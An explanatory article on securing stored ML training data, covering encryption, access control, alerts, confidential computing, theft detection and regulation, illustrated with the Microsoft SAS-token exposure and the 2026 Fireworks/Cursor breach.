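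| | Local noise | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| What a thief learns about one person | A hint that may be wrong | Usually little, unless the generator copied a real record |
| What a thief learns about general patterns | Most of them, less precisely | Those that the generator captured |
| Where the real records are | On people's own devices | In the data that trained the generator |

Neither method does much to stop a thief from building a substitute model. If the bank trains its detector on noisy or synthetic payments, a thief who copies them has exactly the data the bank used. The customers are safer, but the thief can repeat the bank's training just as well as if the bank had used real records.

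## Protecting training data in storage

A payment record crosses the network in under a second, but the bank may keep it in its training table for years. People and programs have to read the table during that time, so the bank can't block all access. It needs to encrypt the table so that a stolen file is unreadable without the key, and to limit which people and programs can get a readable copy.

### Encryption at rest

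Encryption at rest keeps stored files unreadable to anyone without the right key. Large systems usually have two layers of keys:

1. To save a file of payments, the storage system generates a random data key and encrypts the file with it.
2. It sends the data key to a key management service, which encrypts it with a master key. The master key never leaves that service, which usually keeps it in tamper-resistant hardware.
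3. The storage system saves the encrypted data key beside the encrypted file and erases the readable version of both.
4. When an account asks for the file, the system checks the account's permissions. If they are in order, the key management service decrypts the data key, and the storage system decrypts the file and sends it.

The second layer makes keys easier to replace. When the bank changes its master key, it re-encrypts a few thousand short data keys but not the payments.

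Encrypting stored training data keeps someone who steals a disk from reading it, but doesn't stop an attacker who has stolen an analyst's login. The system decrypts the data for whoever uses that login, so the attacker can read everything the analyst can. The large cloud services encrypt stored files by default, so a table that an attacker downloaded from one of them with a stolen password was very probably encrypted in storage.

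How much more encryption can do depends on who controls the master key:

| What the thief has | Cloud company controls the key | Bank encrypts files before uploading them |
|---|---|---|
| A disk from the data centre | Protected | Protected |
| A job at the cloud company, with access to the key service | Exposed | Protected |
| A link that opens the bank's storage | Exposed | Protected |
| The login of an analyst who can use the key | Exposed | Exposed |
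| A malicious program on the training computer | Exposed | Exposed |

With the option in the right-hand column, the bank has to run its own key system, and if it loses the master key it can no longer decrypt the payment records. Some cloud services offer a compromise, in which the bank sets separate permissions for reading a file and for using the key that decrypts it, and an account needs both to see the contents.

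### Splitting the store

Access control covers the cases that encryption doesn't. Its main rule is least privilege, which means giving each account only the access its job requires.

Suppose 60 accounts can read the bank's training table and each can read all of it. A thief who steals any one of them gets two million payments. The bank then divides the store by role:

| Role | Accounts | Payments each can read | Names and card numbers |
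|---|---|---|---|
| Program that computes the features | 1 | 2,000,000 | Yes |
| Training job | 1 | 2,000,000 | No |
| Analyst | 18 | 100,000 | No |
| Annotator | 40 | 50,000 | No |

If a thief now steals one account at random, the average number of payments exposed is

(2,000,000 + 2,000,000 + 18 × 100,000 + 40 × 50,000) / 60 = 130,000

That is 6.5% of the table. The chance of losing the whole table falls from certainty to one in 30, and only one account in 60 exposes names.

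A real thief who wants the full table will target the two programs rather than choose at random, so the bank should concentrate its protection there and let no person log in as either program. An administrator who can change the permissions isn't listed in the table but can grant themselves everything in it, which is a reason to require a second person's approval for such changes.

The division also protects customers better than it protects the model, since someone could still train a good substitute model on an analyst's random 5% of the table.

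Keeping the training job away from the raw payments also limits what malicious software can steal. Training computers run a lot of software from outside the company, and any of it could turn out to be malicious, as LiteLLM did in the attack that led to the Mercor breach. Such a program can't steal the card numbers if the computer it runs on can read only the feature table.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. If the training job gets a new key every hour, a key that someone accidentally saves in a dataset expires long before a stranger finds it. Most of the AWS keys that Truffle Security retested had no such limit and still worked. Hourly keys do little against an intruder who controls the computer that requests them, because the intruder can request the next one too.

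### Microsoft's 38-terabyte exposure

A single link that grants too much access can undo all of these protections. Microsoft's AI researchers ran a public GitHub page, robust-models-transfer, that offered material for image recognition through a link to files in Azure. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* reports that the security firm followed the link in June 2023 and found that it opened the researchers' entire storage account, including 38 terabytes of private data.

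The private data included backups of two employees' computers, which contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 people. Microsoft (2023) confirmed that the account held the backups and messages of two former employees. It said the link exposed no customer data and put no other internal service at risk.

The link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, a signed permission that works for anyone who has the link. Whoever creates a token chooses what it gives access to, what the holder can do and when it expires. The researchers' token gave full control of the whole account, though they could have limited it to reading a single folder.

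According to Wiz's timeline, the first token was posted to GitHub in July 2020 and expired as planned on 5 October 2021, but the next day somebody extended it to 2051. Microsoft recommends a lifetime of an hour or less for these links. A public download page can't work with links that expire that quickly, so the researchers needed somewhere else to put the public files. Wiz recommends a separate storage account for anything a company shares with outsiders, so that even a badly made link exposes only what the company meant to publish.

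Encryption at rest made no difference, because Azure encrypts everything it stores and decrypts it for anyone with a valid token. The account also looked private to an administrator. Wiz explains that a user's own computer signs this kind of token, so Azure has no list of them. The only way to cancel one is therefore to replace the account key, which also cancels every other token signed with that key.

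Microsoft had a scanner that searched its public code for such links and found this one, but the finding was wrongly marked as a false positive. Microsoft cancelled the token two days after Wiz reported it, nearly three years after the token first appeared.

Neither company reports that anyone else misused the link, but this is weak evidence that nobody did. Azure logs the use of these tokens only if the owner has turned on logging for the storage account, and neither company mentions any such logs in its report of the incident.

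The private files that leaked in this case were mostly office backups, so it was only loosely a leak of training data, though it is often described as one. Wiz's article says in its summary that the researchers were sharing training data, and later that they were sharing models. The case is still relevant because AI teams share very large files with outsiders, and here one careless link exposed whatever else was in the store. The link also allowed writing, so an attacker could have replaced the public model files with versions that ran malicious code on the computer of anyone who loaded them.

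### Logs and alerts

An access log records which account read which file and when. An alert notifies someone when the access pattern looks unusual, such as when an annotator downloads a whole slice of the data in one evening.

Suppose an annotator normally opens 400 payments a day and the bank sets an alert at 2,000. A thief who has the annotator's login and stays just under the limit can copy all 50,000 payments in about 25 working days. An alert at 500 would stretch that to about 100 days, but it would also go off whenever an annotator had a busy day. If 60 accounts each work 250 days a year and 1% of those days trigger an alert, the security team gets 150 alerts a year, perhaps none of them a theft, and learns to dismiss them.

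Misuse of the training job's account is even harder to detect. The job reads all two million payments every night, so a thief who uses its account to do the same looks normal. If the job's key works only from the bank's training computers, a thief who copies the key to a computer elsewhere can't use it.

### The Fireworks AI breach

A chain of thefts in October 2026 tested most of these controls. In *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, Greig (2026) reports two intrusions at Fireworks AI, which runs and trains AI models for other businesses. Fireworks discovered the first on 6 October. In the second, intruders broke into a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. On 24 October, they used it to reach the company's development machines and run their own program there. They took billing information, credentials and customers' datasets.

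Fireworks blamed a criminal group that resells stolen access to AI models, a business known as LLMjacking. The thieves may therefore have been after computing power and taken the data only because they could reach it.

TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* notes that Fireworks first said it had found no evidence that anyone had accessed customers' datasets or training data. In a later update, the company said the accessed data included datasets and incomplete models for a limited set of accounts. Early statements like this describe what investigators have found so far, and a company that keeps few logs may find very little.

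Whether the thieves took training data depends on the customer. The clearest case is Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, the attacker used a key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks to copy data from a storage area the two companies shared. The data included traces, which are records of sessions between the coding agent and users who hadn't switched on Privacy Mode. Cursor says it was permitted to train models on these traces. It also says the storage was for "historical offline analysis", so it isn't certain that any model had trained on them. They can still reasonably be counted as training data, because Cursor could train on them and had shared them with a supplier that trains models.

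This is the fullest real example of a training-data access attack so far because of what the attacker did next. The key only let them read old training data, but a few traces contained credentials that nobody had removed, belonging to less than 0.01% of Cursor's customers. Starting from those, the attacker reached some of Cursor's business tools, and from there archived source code, support emails and more credentials. On 29 October, they used one of the stolen credentials to plant a malicious copy of another company's extension in Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours. At most 5,000 users may have received it. The attacker did all this without building a substitute model or doing any machine learning.

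Cursor responded by cancelling the key, replacing the credentials used across its internal systems, restricting more of them to their intended locations and extending its scans for secrets to other internal data. Removing the credentials before saving the traces would probably have stopped the attack at its first step.

Uber lost images of driving licences and the details on them in the same breach, which affected at least 16,236 drivers, according to ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach*. Uber hasn't said why Fireworks had the images, so they may have had nothing to do with training, but its legal filing is a rare public account of how storage controls performed during a theft. Uber had alerts switched on, but none went off because the thief used valid credentials and an approved route for the data. Uber had also set up a separate cloud environment for this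 supplier, which limited the theft because the stolen credentials gave access to nothing else.

Fireworks removed privileges that its accounts didn't need and improved its logging, according to Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information*. 杨 (2026, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*) adds that Fireworks suspended customers' own uploads and downloads of training datasets and moved some training jobs to an isolated environment with extra storage protection. These are all standard recommendations, and Fireworks could have followed them before October.

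### Deleting on schedule

Cursor says most of the stolen traces dated from 2025, so they were at least nine months old when the thief copied them. Deleting traces after six months would have left little in that storage area to steal. But Cursor may have needed them, since old sessions can be useful for training the next model.

A company can set a deletion date when it saves the data, and require a reason from anyone who wants to keep it longer. The bank might keep payment records for a year and then delete all except the confirmed frauds, which are rare and hard to replace. That would leave about 4,000 of two million records.

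Backups usually make deletion difficult, because a deleted payment can survive in last month's copy. If the bank encrypts each month's payments with a different data key, it can destroy a month's key to make all encrypted copies of that month's payments unreadable, wherever they are stored. This does not remove copies that somebody has already decrypted, or anything a trained model has memorised.

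### Protecting data while a computer uses it

Data protected by ordinary encryption has to be decrypted for training, because the processor needs readable numbers. A bank that rents computers from a cloud company therefore has to trust that company during training, even if the bank holds the encryption keys.

Trusted hardware reduces the need for that trust. The processor keeps a protected area of memory encrypted and decrypts it only inside the chip, so the computer's owner can't read it in the normal way. Before sending any data, the bank asks for an attestation, a statement signed with a key built into the chip that identifies the chip and the software running on it. The bank's key service releases the data key only if both match what the bank expects.

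The slowdown from confidential computing depends heavily on how much data moves between chips. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) found that it slowed most typical language model queries by less than 7% on a single graphics processor. Training on several processors slows down much more, because they constantly exchange updates and have to encrypt each one. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that training steps took about eight times as long on average with four processors. Nvidia built encryption into the direct links between its later Blackwell chips, which should reduce this slowdown considerably.

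The known weakness of trusted hardware is physical access. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, in which they put a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD's protected environments, including keys for signing attestations, so they could make an unprotected computer pass as a protected one. Intel and AMD don't promise protection against physical attacks. But the cloud company's staff have physical access to a rented server, and they are the people the bank wanted protection from. Trusted hardware therefore offers less protection than its marketing suggests, though it does make such a theft harder and riskier for a dishonest technician.

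With homomorphic encryption, the bank doesn't have to trust the hardware, because the computer adds and multiplies encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The bank decrypts only the result. Training takes a great many additions and multiplications, and each is far slower on encrypted numbers. Han, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Logistic Regression on Homomorphic Encrypted Data at Scale*, trained a simple model on 422,108 encrypted financial records with 200 features each. This took about 17 hours on one machine, when it would normally take minutes. If the time grows in proportion to the number of records, the bank's two million would take more than three days. Software and chips have improved since then, but training a large language model this way is still far from practical.

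Li and Micciancio showed in 2021 that with the kind of homomorphic encryption most used for machine learning, someone who sees both the encrypted data and the exact decrypted results can work out the secret key. Adding a little noise to the results before sharing them prevents this.

### Finding out that someone has a copy

Most of these controls can fail without anyone noticing, so a data owner may also want a way to discover a theft afterwards. The simplest is a planted marker, such as a fake cloud key that the bank hides in its training table. The key opens nothing, but it triggers an alert when somebody tries it. An alert proves that a person or program read that record and used the key. It doesn't prove bad intent, because researchers who scan for leaked credentials test them too. A theft may also trigger no alert, since a careful thief may recognise the trap or have no interest in keys.

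Invented payments, like those in the supplier slices, help only if the stolen table turns up for sale.

It is harder to show that somebody trained a model on stolen data. One good method is for the bank to invent 50 pairs of similar payments and toss a coin for each pair to decide which payment goes into the training table. The bank then gives both payments in each pair to a suspect model and guesses that the model was trained on the one it scores more confidently. If the model wasn't trained on the table, each guess has a 50% chance of being right, whatever the model is like. The bank can therefore calculate its false-alarm rate exactly. If it requires at least 35 correct guesses, the rate is about 0.3%.

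The rate of missed thefts depends on how strongly the model memorized the table. If guesses are right 75% of the time for a model trained on the table, the bank reaches the cut-off of 35 correct guesses in about 84% of cases. With 20 pairs and a cut-off of 16, which gives a false-alarm rate of 0.6%, it would catch only 41% of thefts. Banaei and colleagues found, using their own coin-flipped documents, that large language models memorize much less than this when they train on each text once.

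A watermark spreads the mark over real records, so there are no invented ones for a thief to find and remove. *Radioactive Data* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2020) made tiny changes to photographs so that each class of image shifted slightly in a secret random direction, as measured by a neural network. Training on these photographs shifts a model's parameters in the same direction, so the owner can check for the mark by measuring the angle between the parameters and the secret direction. In a space of 512 dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular, with a cosine typically around 0.04 or less. A cosine of 0.2 would occur by chance about three times in a million. The method could detect the mark with less than a one in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, even when only 1% of the training images carried it.

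Payment records have much less room than photographs for invisible changes. The bank could mark its records by altering the pennies, but a thief who rounds every amount to the nearest pound removes the mark without knowing it is there.

Dataset inference needs no preparation. The owner tests whether the suspect model behaves differently on records from the training data than on similar records it can't have seen. Each record provides very weak evidence, but the evidence adds up over many records. Suppose training on a record raises the model's confidence by 0.3 standard deviations on average. If the owner knows precisely how confident the model is about unseen records, the average over 100 training records will typically be three standard errors above the average for unseen records. A gap that large happens by chance about once in 700 tries.

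Maini, Yaghini and Papernot introduced the method in *Dataset Inference* (2021) and reported more than 99% confidence after revealing only 50 training records. Its weak point is the comparison group, which has to resemble the training records, as in membership inference. If it doesn't, testing more records only makes a wrong answer look more certain. In *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (2022), Szyller, Zhang and colleagues found that the method could falsely accuse a model whose developer had independently collected data of the same kind, and that a thief could escape detection through adversarial training.

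*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) reported no false accusations for language models on a public collection of text. But its threshold allowed a one-in-ten chance of error per test, which is far too loose for a lawsuit. The method also needs unpublished text of exactly the same kind as the training data, such as an author's discarded drafts.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) rightly argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that an owner can't prove a model used their data without knowing how often the test would flag a model that didn't. Nobody can retrain a large model without the disputed data to measure this. Randomly chosen markers avoid the problem because the owner can calculate the false positive rate from the random choice, but the owner has to plant them before the data is stolen.

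All the tests on models also require access to the suspect model. A record company can query a public song generator, but the bank can't query a substitute that a thief keeps on a laptop, so none of these methods would reveal the attack that the 2016 survey describes.

### What official guidance and the law require

The most specific official advice is *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK published in May 2025. Several of its ten recommendations help prevent unauthorized reading of the data: classifying it by sensitivity and controlling access to it, encrypting it at rest, in transit and during processing, storing it on certified devices, and erasing it securely before reusing or discarding a drive. The agencies also suggest giving a model's outputs the same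 classification as the data that went into it, which is sensible because a model can reveal a lot about the records it was trained on.

However, the agencies examine only three risks in detail: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and drift, which is gradual change in the data that a deployed model receives. Theft isn't one of them. This focus matches the emphasis on poisoning in the 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy.

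Other work at NIST gives more attention to theft. Its *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) recommends that developers protect training data from unauthorised access as well as from changes, and that they keep monitoring the data's confidentiality unless the data is public. In August 2025, NIST announced a plan to adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI systems, and in December 2025 it released a preliminary draft adapting its Cybersecurity Framework to them. All of these are voluntary for private companies.

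Article 32 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires any organisation that handles personal data to have security "appropriate to the risk", taking account of cost and the current state of technology. It mentions encryption, replacing names with codes, and regularly testing whether the measures work. Organisations that break it can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under a separate article, a company that loses properly encrypted data usually doesn't have to tell the people the data is about. None of this applies to data that isn't about people, so the GDPR doesn't cover a stolen set of grading rubrics, however much it cost to write.

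Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to resist outsiders' attempts to change how they behave. The attacks developers must address, where appropriate, include data poisoning, adversarial examples and "confidentiality attacks". The Act doesn't define confidentiality attacks, so it is unclear whether copying a training table from a server is one. Article 15 doesn't apply to the bank's fraud detection system in this example, because the Act's list of high-risk financial systems covers credit scoring but explicitly excludes fraud detection. The duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

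### Whether anyone has measured the effect

No study seems to have compared how often training data is stolen with and without these controls. The most quoted figure comes from IBM's 2025 *Cost of a Data Breach Report*. Of the organisations it studied, 13% reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those said they lacked proper access controls for AI. Without the same figure for organisations that had no breach, this can't show that the controls work. If 97% of all organisations lacked them, the breach rate would be the same with or without them.

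There is better evidence for requiring a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone, on ordinary accounts. In *How Effective Is Multifactor Authentication at Deterring Cyberattacks?*, Meyer, Romero and colleagues (2023) estimated that this cut the risk of compromise for Microsoft business accounts by more than 98%, even when the password had already leaked. Microsoft sells this protection and the researchers worked there, but the effect is so large that a moderate bias wouldn't change the advice. The benefit should carry over to the bank's analysts and annotators, who log in as people. It doesn't extend to a key like the one Cursor issued to Fireworks, because a program has no phone to receive a code. In most systems, the accounts that can read the whole training set belong to programs.
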